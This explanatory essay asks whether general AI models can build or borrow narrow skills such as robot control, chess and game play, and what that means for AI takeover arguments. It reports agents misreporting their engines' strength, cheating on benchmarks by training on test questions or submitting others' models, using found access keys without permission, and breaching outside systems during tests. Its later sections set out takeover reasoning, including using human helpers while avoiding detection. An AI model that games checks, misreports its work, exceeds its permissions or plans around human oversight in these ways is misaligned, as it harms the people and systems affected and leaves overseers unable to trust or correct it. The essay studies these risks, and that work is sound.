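Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large general model. The largest collection of robot demonstrations reported at the time contained only about one year of data. At that rate, he wrote, a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would be available in 100,000 years.

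Goldberg doesn't expect it to take nearly that long. The calculation assumes that people will keep collecting only one year of data per year, but 10,000 robots working around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years. It also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, but a twenty-year-old can handle almost any household object after only about 13 years awake, though she was born with hands and reflexes shaped by evolution.

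Companies have already collected far more than one year of data. Generalist had over 500,000 hours, or about 57 years, by April 2026. Li reports that Generalist's GEN-1 model succeeded 99% of the time on average on several simple tasks, up from 64% for the previous generation. In October, Nature Will (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of first-person recordings, or about 114 years. Scale AI, which supplies training data, collected over 100,000 hours of robotics data in a single year, according to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*.

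If recordings of people count, the largest of these collections is still nearly 900 times smaller than Goldberg's 100,000 years. But GEN-1's improvement suggests that a robot can become very reliable at simple tasks long before that gap closes. It also supports the idea that a lack of data, and not only the long evolution that Moravec emphasised, explains much of why robots lag behind chatbots. However, more data may not have been the only difference between the two generations.

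Developers have three main ways to get data without steering robots by hand. Simulation, the cheapest, works well for teaching robots to walk, fly or do backflips. Goldberg says it is notoriously unreliable for teaching them to handle objects, which depends heavily on friction, slight bending and exactly where surfaces touch. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

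Video of people is the second source. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but a flat picture doesn't show precisely how the fingers move in three dimensions, or how hard they press. Goldberg didn't expect anyone to solve this problem soon. Companies can avoid part of it by recording people for this purpose, for example with cameras that show what the person sees, but they still have to adapt a human hand's movements to a gripper.

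Goldberg favours the third source, robots that already do useful work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. Waymo's driverless taxis also collect data while they work. Both companies combine learning with older engineering methods, such as explicit calculations of how an arm should move, so that the robots are reliable enough to be useful before they have learned everything from data.

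A company that follows this plan masters one narrow job and then moves to a similar one, as Ambi moved from sorting packages to stacking them. Hanson would expect this kind of progress. But Goldberg thinks Sutton's bitter lesson will eventually hold for robots too, and general learning methods will overtake the hand-built parts.

### General models at the controls

Until recently, general models were very bad at controlling robots directly. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested several on LIBERO, the set of simulated arm tasks that includes Libero-Long. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of its attempts, while MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, scored 86%. No general model could control a humanoid robot without a separate program that could already move it. But newer models did better than older ones. On Anthropic's combined score for different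 robots, the older Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 and Mythos Preview scored 0.389.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Robocurve, an independent group that tests robot models, found that Astra put a block into a bowl in 95% of attempts, compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5. Astra specified the gripper's positions itself. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and after five tries it painted a good copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra also briefly had the highest score on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialist robot models.

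Astra's lead on RoboDojo depended on which tasks the designers had included. It did very well at tasks that needed knowledge but only simple movements, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled with tasks that needed precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. The best specialist models had the opposite strengths, so a few more precision tasks might have put one of them first.

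Astra also pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. Claude Opus 5 has the same weakness. When Robocurve covered a bowl with a piece of paper and asked for a block to be put inside, Opus 5 took seven minutes to do it, compared with seven seconds for a specialist model.

In November the evaluation company Artificial Analysis published a test of nine general models, each controlling a simulated humanoid robot with three-fingered hands. The models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the models had five practice runs at each of ten tasks before the attempts that counted. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 out of 100, compared with 46 for the September version of Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra played a toy piano perfectly. Every model steered the robot through a warehouse without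 bumping into the packages.

None of the models got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total. Any model that got a box onto a shelf did so by squeezing it between the robot's palms, without closing the fingers. In a separate test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although the researchers had told them it was fragile.

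These results look like a robot version of Moravec's paradox. The models are best at knowing what to do and at moving from place to place, and worst at gripping, which a small child does without effort. Their ability to move robots has improved surprisingly fast, apparently without long training on each robot. Better reasoning may partly explain this. Astra is also much better than earlier models at building 3D computer models, and may have learned about shapes and positions from that. Outsiders don't know enough about its training to tell which mattered more.

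Excellent performance at one physical task is weak evidence of skill at others. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, a robot ran the 100 metres in less time than the human world record. The sprinting robots ran into a barrier at the end instead of stopping as a person would, and one caught fire.

Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model might become very good at both reasoning and movement. But Zeyu Shen, at Princeton, doubts that models like Astra will take over robotics, because they react too slowly to sudden changes and are too large to run on board a robot. A robot that relied on one would also be unable to act if its internet connection failed.

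Some of the slowness comes from the way people connect the model to the robot. Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let it adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once, instead of pausing to reason after each one. The same model succeeded in all ten attempts and typically took four minutes, and the average cost of running it fell from $164 to $13 per attempt.

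## Can a general AI build or borrow the skills it lacks?

A general AI that plays chess badly could ask a chess program for the best move. Armstrong considered this kind of borrowing in the second question of *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, where he asked whether building high-performance narrow AIs makes it much easier for a general AI to gain the same skills. The AI could also write its own chess program or train a neural network to play. These routes require very different amounts of resources, and chess makes them easy to compare because players have numerical ratings.

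Chess players use Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If one player has a rating D points higher than the other, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. *LLM CHESS* (2025) estimated the ratings of several language models by having them choose their own moves against a chess program set to play weakly. The best, OpenAI's o3, reached about 758, slightly above average and far below a human master. Newer models may well do better.

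### Using or copying a specialist

Stockfish is free and plays chess far better than any person. A language model can send it the position and play the move it returns, and a model that does this without mistakes plays exactly as well as Stockfish. Connecting the two takes a few lines of code, and each move takes a little computing time.

Most tools are harder to use, because the user has to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how well language models do this in Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player computer game in which players buy creatures and arrange them for automatic fights. Five models answered 144 questions about short-term decisions, such as which arrangement of creatures was most likely to win the next fight. They answered first from text alone and then with a simulator that could play out the next fight 256 times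 for any option they tried.

| Model | Correct from text alone | Correct with the simulator | Typical time per question with the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 97% | 21 seconds |
| GLM-5.3 | 38% | 81% | 11 seconds |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 26% | 65% | 39 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24% | 64% | 42 seconds |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 32% | 41% | 18 seconds |

Every model improved with the simulator, but they still performed unequally. Intern-S2-Preview used it more than any other model but gained only nine points. The models tried illegal moves, lost track of which card was in which position, and ran out of attempts before testing the best option. Kimi-K2.6's score on questions about what to buy fell from 25% to zero. General ability seems to help a lot with using a tool well, though the comparison isn't entirely fair to three of the models, including Intern-S2-Preview, because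 they ran without step-by-step reasoning.

The simulator was also too slow for real play. A late turn can involve about a hundred actions in two minutes, which leaves roughly one second for each.

An AI can copy a specialist as well as consult it. DeepMind never released AlphaZero's code, but *Learning to Play* describes how other programmers rebuilt it from the published papers. One version began as a course project, and its code takes about an afternoon to understand. An AI can also learn from games a specialist has already played. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a chess network trained on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open version of AlphaZero, had played against itself. Using these games let the researchers skip the step that takes by far the most computation in AlphaZero's method, which is generating them.

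For chess, the answer to Armstrong's second question is clearly yes. Any AI with an internet connection can use the thousands of hours of human work that went into chess programs. But an AI can borrow only what somebody has built. In the humanoid robot test described earlier, the general models could rely on an existing controller for balance but had no equally good one for the fingers.

### Writing a program

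If no suitable specialist exists, a general AI that programs well might write one. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, tried this with chess. Between February and April 2026, Acher asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write chess engines in 17 programming languages. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and correct its own mistakes. Acher installed missing software, reported errors and asked for stronger play, but he never suggested a chess idea or a programming method.

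The agents produced 34 engines. The best, in Java, had a rating of 2096, give or take 132, which is about the level of a strong club player. It took three prompts and would have cost about $8 at Anthropic's list prices. According to the formula, a player with o3's rating of 758 would score about one point in 2,200 games against it. That figure is very rough because the two ratings come from different sets of opponents, but the gap is still very large. The model that wrote the engine was also newer than o3 and from another company.

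Most of the engines were much weaker, with a median rating between 1400 and 1700, and some in unsuitable languages were so slow that they lost on time. Most agents estimated their engines' ratings 200 to 1,100 points too high, usually because they had played too few test games with too little time per move. One agent claimed a rating of 2481 for an engine that Acher and Jézéquel measured at 1403. An AI that misjudges its progress like this while trying to acquire a skill without supervision may stop working when the skill is still poor. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) scored more than 5,000 saved versions of game-playing programs that agents had written and found a similar weakness. The agents investigated small problems carefully but seldom checked the program they finally delivered, and improvement levelled off early.

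The agents sometimes used existing software when they were supposed to write their own. When Acher asked for a chess engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, Codex's early drafts worked out the moves with an existing Python library and used CSS only to draw the board. This was cheating in an experiment about programming languages, but it would have been sensible for an AI that only needed to play chess.

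Chess is an easy case in another way. People have been writing about chess programs for decades, and although the agents didn't copy existing engines, they reused well-known ideas. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, included games that the language model couldn't have read about. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten games, four of which they had invented. Their method works like this:

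1. The system plays five games with random moves and records them.
2. Gemini reads the written rules and the recordings, then writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the position after each move and detects the end of the game. The researchers call this program a code world model.
3. Automatic tests compare the program's predictions with the recordings. Gemini sees the failures and corrects the program, up to 500 times if necessary.
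4. During a real game, a standard search method runs 1,000 simulations inside the program before each move and picks the most promising one.

Lehrach and colleagues tested this system, in which Gemini doesn't choose any moves, against Gemini itself, which read the same rules and recordings but had to choose moves directly. The system did as well or better in nine of the ten games, and in Connect Four it won all 200 matches. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a similar result in Connect Four, 29 wins to one, from experiments that cost about $2 altogether.

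The system also won all 200 games of an invented chess variant, but Gemini forfeited 189 of them, mostly by failing to produce a legal move. The result shows that Gemini could write down unfamiliar rules better than it could follow them, but it is weak evidence of how well the system plays chess. An invented version of noughts and crosses is better evidence, because the system won 182 of 200 games and neither side forfeited any.

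The method failed on gin rummy. After 500 rounds of corrections, Gemini's program still predicted only about three-quarters of the test positions correctly, probably because the game's scoring procedure is complicated and five random games show little of it. Against an opponent with the correct rules, the system forfeited 94% of its games. Gin rummy is an ordinary card game with published rules, so this was a fairly easy test, though Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model.

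Coding agents can write programs for robots too. In *CaP-X* (2026), agents combine ready-made functions for seeing and moving into a program for each task. The best version reached nearly human reliability at several handling tasks, in simulation and on physical robots, without further training of the language model. Some of the skill came from the ready-made functions, so the agents partly borrowed it.

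*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) describes an agent that improves its program by trying it on a real robot, asking for a demonstration when it needs one. The finished program runs without a person or language model. This avoids one of the problems with Astra's control of robots, its long pauses to think, because the program reuses thinking the agent has already done.

### Training a model

Handwritten programs work badly when nobody can state the rules for doing a task well, as with recognising a face. The usual alternative is to train a neural network, which now takes little computing power for chess. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small network that trained for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, or 480 card-hours, not counting several earlier attempts with weaker designs. With 100,000 searches per move, it reached a rating of 3251. AlphaZero needed about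 20,000 chip-hours to overtake Stockfish, though the chips and the opponents were different.

Whether an AI can manage such a project itself is a harder question. In the most impressive attempt so far, Ma and Wang's main experiment, a team of AI agents running on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had to build a strong Hearthstone Battlegrounds player. Nobody had a complete simulator of the game, so the agents wrote one, covering 978 cards and other items. They then trained a network on it by reinforcement learning, using about 570,000 simulated games in each stage.

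After 20 days, the network was among the top 100 players on its server. Over its last 20 results, it did better than the ten highest-rated players had done over theirs. But 20 results is a small sample, and at least one opponent had a much higher rating than the network, so its top-100 place is the safer measure of its strength.

The language models built the network in under three weeks, though they can't play nearly as well as it does. On a set of questions about which play is best, the network got 91% right, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Claude Opus 5.5. It took 0.03 seconds per decision.

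The agents had some help from Ma and Wang, who sent them 418 messages, about a quarter of which set or changed a goal, and ruled on game mechanics that the data left unclear. Ma and Wang also supplied a lot of computing power. The 23 versions of the network that passed the agents' own tests took about 1,900 hours of training on high-end chips, and discarded experiments took another 16,700.

A newly trained language model is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions, and developers fix this with further training, called post-training. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives this smaller task to an AI agent, which has ten hours and one high-end chip to raise a model's score on a given test. In March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained.

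Agents have improved since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports November results for one small model, Qwen3-4B, which scored 4.5% before post-training. The best general coding agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | After the agent's training | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 94% | 84% |
| School arithmetic | 75% | 82% |
| Short programming problems | 56% | 70% |
| Advanced science | 30% | 33% |
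| Health questions | 28% | 30% |
| Competition mathematics | 15% | 27% |
| Difficult open-ended requests | 14% | 49% |
| Weighted average | 36% | 45% |

The agent did best where a program can easily check the answer, and worst at open-ended requests, where quality is a matter of judgement. Its job was also easier than the official developers' in one respect, because it could train for each test separately, while they had to produce one model for everything. Post-training mostly brings out what a model has already learned from text, so an agent that can improve a model's arithmetic in ten hours might make no progress in teaching it to control a robot arm.

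Agents in *PostTrainBench* sometimes cheated as well. Some trained on the test questions. Others downloaded a model that somebody had already post-trained and submitted it as their own, which, like Codex's use of a chess library, took less work than building the skill themselves. Some also found access keys and used them without permission to generate training data.

Researchers are now trying to make language models better at training other language models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a large supply of post-training practice tasks meant to teach this skill.

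### Superpowers and services

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed six "superpowers" that an AI might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He argued that an AI good at improving its own intelligence could acquire any of the others it lacked by redesigning itself. He thought other starting points might work too. A brilliant strategist, for example, might arrange for human researchers to improve it.

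If Bostrom is right, knowing whether an AI is good at AI research is much more informative than knowing which skills it has today. Armstrong excluded AIs that excel at AI research from his first question, and in 2013 they seemed a special case. Programming is now among the things that general models do best, so such AIs have become the usual case.

All six superpowers are intellectual, however, so Bostrom's argument applies less directly to physical skills such as gripping a sponge. Books and websites also don't contain everything a hacker or strategist needs to know. An AI that keeps redesigning itself might even have to relearn its other skills after each redesign. That would give it a reason to put off learning them, and the delay would give people more time to notice what it was doing.

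Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people should picture advanced AI as many systems rather than a single mind. He expected each system to provide a service, such as translation, and some to develop new services. On this view, general intelligence is the capacity to develop capabilities, and no single system needs to have them all.

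GPT-6 Astra plays Hearthstone worse than the network it helped to build. On Drexler's view, this doesn't matter, because people who want a strong player can get one. He also thought that an AI needn't modify itself to add a capability. Ma and Wang's agents, for example, produced a separate network with 18 million parameters, which is tiny by modern standards, without changing the language models they ran on.

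Bostrom and Drexler disagree about whether the result would be one powerful agent or a large collection of tools under human direction, which matters a great deal for safety. But both assume that skill at AI research can be used to acquire other skills. If so, a general AI that is bad at many tasks could become good at any one of them within a few weeks.

### Does skill at AI research convert?

The evidence that AI systems are becoming good at AI research is strong but mostly comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures. They also describe work inside an AI company, where Claude has excellent tools and colleagues who can correct it.

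*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026), an independent study, reports less encouraging results. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two then-unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge work on their own subject harshly, but other evidence also suggests that agents are better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones are worth doing or what they show.

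This weakness matters more for some skills than for others. An AI needs no new ideas to play chess at a high level, because people have published several methods that work. The same was largely true of Hearthstone. Ma and Wang's agents used a standard learning method and a standard type of network, and most of the effort went into making the simulator match the real game. An AI that can do only the engineering could acquire many skills this way.

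For other skills, nobody knows a good method yet. If the best roboticists can't make a robot load a dishwasher reliably, an agent that only follows their papers won't either. It would have to find something they have missed, which is the part of research where Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed. But developers may need only more data for robots, in which case good engineering might be enough, and the AI's progress would depend on how fast it could collect the data.

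### Data, hardware and testing time

Building or borrowing a skill is usually harder than it is in chess. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) notes that AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero both rely on an exact simulator of the game. An AI with a robot arm has no such simulator for its task.

Ma and Wang's agents ran into this problem even in a computer game. Their tenth version won 24% of its simulated games, nearly twice as many as the version before. On the real server, its rating then fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. Software failures affected more than half of those games, but the agents also found a weakness in early play that had not shown up in the simulator. A new search method also seemed to raise the win rate by almost 24 percentage points, but the simulator was giving the search access to future random events. The gain disappeared when the agents fixed this.

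Real games exposed 184 faults, including 46 in the rules and card data. When the agents also adjusted the simulated opponents to match those in real games, the network's win rate rose from 21% to 27% with the same amount of training.

These real games were slow. One processor core could simulate about 200 complete games a second with simple scripted players, while the network played only 392 real games in two weeks. More intelligent agents might have learned more from each game, but they would still have had to wait for the other seven players.

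Robots are slower still, and they break things. *ACE-CaP-0* names the cost of physical experiments as a central difficulty, and its agent uses simulation only selectively. Each finished program went through 30 trials, which is enough to tell a good program from a bad one but not to tell a good one from a slightly better one. If a program succeeds 90% of the time, the standard error after 30 trials is

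√(0.9 × 0.1 / 30) ≈ 5.5 percentage points.

Reducing that to one percentage point would take 900 trials, or 15 hours at a minute each. An agent that went through 23 versions, as Ma and Wang's did, would need more than 14 days of testing on one robot, even if it wrote each new version instantly.

Twenty robots could do the same testing in less than a day. Drexler cites self-driving vehicles as an example of how much machines can gain by pooling their experience. But someone has to build, house and repair twenty robots. The arm itself may also be the problem. If the gripper has no sense of touch, the AI can design a better one in an afternoon, but then has to wait weeks for the parts.

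## Does an AI need these skills to be dangerous?

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe often depend on the link between general intelligence and narrow skills, though few of them say so. A simple argument that an AI could take control of the world goes like this:

1. People will build an AI that is much better than they are at some important kind of mental work.
2. The AI will also be good at whatever else it needs to overpower people, or will soon become good at it.
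3. Its goals will conflict with what people want, and taking control would help it achieve them.
4. People will be unable to stop an AI with those skills and goals.

Premise 2 is the step from general intelligence to narrow skills. Armstrong's AI, which has better social abilities than anyone but can't control a robot, would satisfy premise 1 but might not satisfy premise 2. Some writers make the step true by definition. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work that matters. Such a system would have almost any mental skill it needed, but premise 1 then becomes the much bolder prediction that people will build something good at nearly everything.

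An AI also needs only enough skills for one workable plan, and it may find substitutes for those it lacks. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a plan requires three skills, and the AI has a 70% chance of having each. If the skills are unrelated, its chance of having all three is 0.7³, or about 34%. If general intelligence brings either all of them or none, the chance is 70%. If the skills are unrelated but the AI has a 50% chance of finding a substitute for any it lacks, its chance of meeting each requirement is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and its chance of meeting all three is 0.85³, or about 61%. Good substitutes could therefore make an AI nearly as dangerous as it would be if the skills came together.

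### Davis, MIRI and the word "intelligence"

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued against premise 2. He thought Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity and assumed that enough of it would bring almost unlimited power. In Bostrom's scenarios, an AI quickly becomes incomparably good at technology and at manipulating people just because it is superintelligent, and it can then outwit eight billion people who do not want to be enslaved. Davis expected Bostrom to defend the single quantity as a simplification, but he argued that without it there was much less reason to expect rapid progress from human to superhuman intelligence.

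Davis also doubted that more intelligence always means much more power. He pointed out that brains had grown enormously before humans appeared, yet no earlier species gained the kind of power humans have. Bostrom compared a superintelligence among people to a person among mice, and Davis asked what would happen if it were more like an elephant among mice.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI expected AIs to be superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, and didn't defend a single scale. It argued that what mattered was which skills they had. For example, a self-improving AI would tend to learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting, because engineering helps with a much wider variety of goals.

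MIRI quotes philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument to show that it doesn't need the word "intelligence". People may build systems that are better at programming than they are, and those systems may build better ones still. If programming ability correlates with other reasoning abilities, those will also improve explosively. This version avoids Davis's complaint about a single quantity, but it still depends on much of premise 2. MIRI seems aware of the problem, since it lists as a separate question whether other abilities would keep up with programming or lag far behind. It also sees no obvious reason to expect AIs to have anything as informative as the g factor. Language models' scores on text tests have since been found to share a strong common factor. That supports MIRI's case for mental skills like science, but hardly at all for physical ones like gripping.

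Davis said that running faster only saves time, because a slower machine can do the same things if people wait. MIRI answered that saving time could make an enormous difference. AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. But MIRI conceded that if a discovery requires a particle accelerator, building the accelerator may take longer than the thinking. Speed is therefore a better reason to expect superhuman mathematics than superhuman skill with a robot arm, which takes physical practice.

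Davis and MIRI also disagreed about which skills an AI must start with. Davis assumed that anyone who built a general AI would already have solved computer vision. MIRI replied that developers might build one that couldn't see and ask it to solve vision for them. Developers ended up teaching models to see without waiting for an AI that could do the research. Still, MIRI's reply shows why a gap in an AI's skills might not last, since the AI could help close it.

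*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* develops Davis's first complaint, arguing that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses and switches between them as his argument requires. It rates how plausible four important steps would be under each sense.

| Step in Bostrom's argument | Ability to do most human mental tasks | A single measurable quantity | Skill at prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
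| The AI improves very quickly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| It gains all six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It has an absurd goal, such as making paperclips | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| It never changes its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes every step likely, so the post concludes that the argument fails. It is right that an argument can't rely on a word that changes meaning halfway through. But the post admits that its own ratings are vague and subjective. "Highly unlikely" seems too strong for an AI that is excellent at planning but lacks the other superpowers, because it could plan to acquire them or to use somebody else's skills. A commenter noted that an AI could improve several abilities at once, so rapid improvement doesn't require a single quantity. An AI also might not need all six superpowers to take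 control.

### Substitutes for missing skills

Robot control is probably one of the easier skills for a dangerous AI to do without. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* compares AIs without bodies to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. We would have good reason to worry about such people even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth.

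In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a powerful AI that has no body but can use a computer to order materials, give people directions and control existing robots or laboratory equipment. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving as bodies for hostile AIs. It adds that existing security practices could reduce this risk if people apply them properly.

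Other skills also have substitutes, but some of the substitutes are hard to use.

| Skill | Possible substitute | What the AI would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | Paid or persuaded people, or existing machines | Money, persuasion or access to the machines |
| Recognising images | A specialist program | The ability to connect the program and use its results |
| Expert knowledge | Human experts or published work | The ability to ask good questions and check the answers |
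| Breaking into computers | Access that people have already given it | Their trust |
| Persuading people | Money, or an ally who does the talking | A source of money, or a way to win over the ally |
| Planning | An ally who plans well and wants the same thing | The ability to choose that ally wisely |

Planning is the hardest skill to replace, because choosing and supervising a substitute also takes planning. Persuasion and computer intrusion also matter because they give an AI access to other people's labor and machines. Armstrong's socially gifted AI might therefore be more dangerous than one with excellent robot control and poor social skills.

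People in power already rely on other people's skills. A general doesn't need to know how to drive a tank, but he does need soldiers who follow his orders, and an AI's helpers might refuse or tell someone. If each helper independently has a 1% chance of reporting the AI, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10% with ten helpers and 63% with a hundred. The AI could lower the risk by not telling people what their work is for, though a large project would still leave traces. Human helpers could therefore do a few physical jobs for an AI much more reliably than they could replace an army of robots.

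An AI that can't load a dishwasher can still do some kinds of harm, because they require no physical work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, breaking into its computer systems during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

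The incidents are good evidence that digital skill alone can cause real harm, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI could take over the world. Developers were testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, and METR thought the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. However, OpenAI says the attack ended on 13 July and that it didn't discover its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

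### Could an AI survive without people?

An AI that killed everyone would also lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips. RAND examined this problem in a 2025 report on nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate changes to the climate. According to The Sociable, it concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it;
- access to key systems that link computers with physical equipment;
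- the ability to survive without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't detect it.

RAND's team thought that an AI lacking any of these would fail, according to a Common Dreams article (2025). Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he worried more about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI.

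Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that once people had lost control, they would probably never regain it, so the AI could take as long as it liked to carry out the rest of its plan. If that is right, a lack of robots might delay extinction without preventing a takeover.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, makes a similar distinction in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its power supply, mine quartz, make chips and build robots. AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they could kill everyone without dooming themselves. But she thinks they might take over the world and stay in control while still depending on people for physical work. In January 2026 she wrote that a self-sufficient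 population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates that forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen. He has watched delivery robots and driverless cars work well in trials and then take years to spread. He also thinks humanoid robots will need much better hands, and bodies that don't need repairs every few days, whereas Cotra thinks robots' main problem is their brains.

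Lee accepts that an AI could run a society much earlier if people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, though he hopes they would refuse. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough to do the work that millions of robots couldn't. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because somebody has to be in each mine, forest and crawl space where a robot gets stuck.

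Much of their disagreement is about how easily a general intelligence can learn narrow skills. Lee says that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a fault in one machine. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AIs on that work. She also says that a sufficiently general AI could learn it from textbooks and by trial and error, which is premise 2 applied to chip-making.

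### How far physical work might lag behind

Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* notes that AI has progressed more slowly in robotics than in language and images, so it might automate a large share of office work before it takes over physical jobs. Several researchers have tried to estimate how long the delay would be.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They then imagine a sudden, massive demand for robots at the end of 2027, once robots can do most manual work. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Manufacturers would also run short of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. Today's entire output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and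 Rivière think it is clearly feasible to make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausible to make 5 to 10 million. They assume that ordinary human engineers manage the expansion.

Whether that is fast depends a lot on how reliable the robots are. Suppose AIs need to replace 50 million people who each work 40 hours a week. A robot that worked all 168 hours in a week, at a person's pace, could replace 4.2 of them, so about 12 million robots would be enough. Factories making 5 to 10 million a year could build those in about 1.2 to 2.4 years. If breakdowns and charging limited each robot to 40 hours a week, they would need 5 to 10 years, even if no robots wore out. Lee guesses it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good working prototype to 100 million or more affordable robots.

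In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects a shorter delay. He used American data on what each industry buys from the others to model an economy in which AI can do all human mental work. Total output would take several years to double because there would be few robots at first, but robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years. *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, a LessWrong post, breaks down the work needed for an economy of this kind to keep building itself. More than half is unnecessary or can be done remotely, 6% is operating machines such as cranes, 8% is inspecting and measuring, and 33% requires movement and dexterity. The post's guess is that today's robot bodies could do all but a few percent of the tasks if a good enough mind controlled them.

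These estimates are mostly about building enough robots, and less about whether an AI could control them. Binder thinks it could, because doing every remote job already requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and the ability to keep learning. That is plausible for an AI that can do every remote job. But an AI could be superhuman at programming and persuasion long before it could do every other remote job, and Binder's argument doesn't apply to that AI.

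The LessWrong post adds that people with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, can farm and weld. Crude hands can therefore do a lot of work, but the people using them have brains that evolved to control a body. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI to take over AI research first and then learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need. If she is right, the delay might be only the time needed to build and install the machines. If AIs still need separate training for each physical skill, it could be much longer.

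### Judging an AI by its skills

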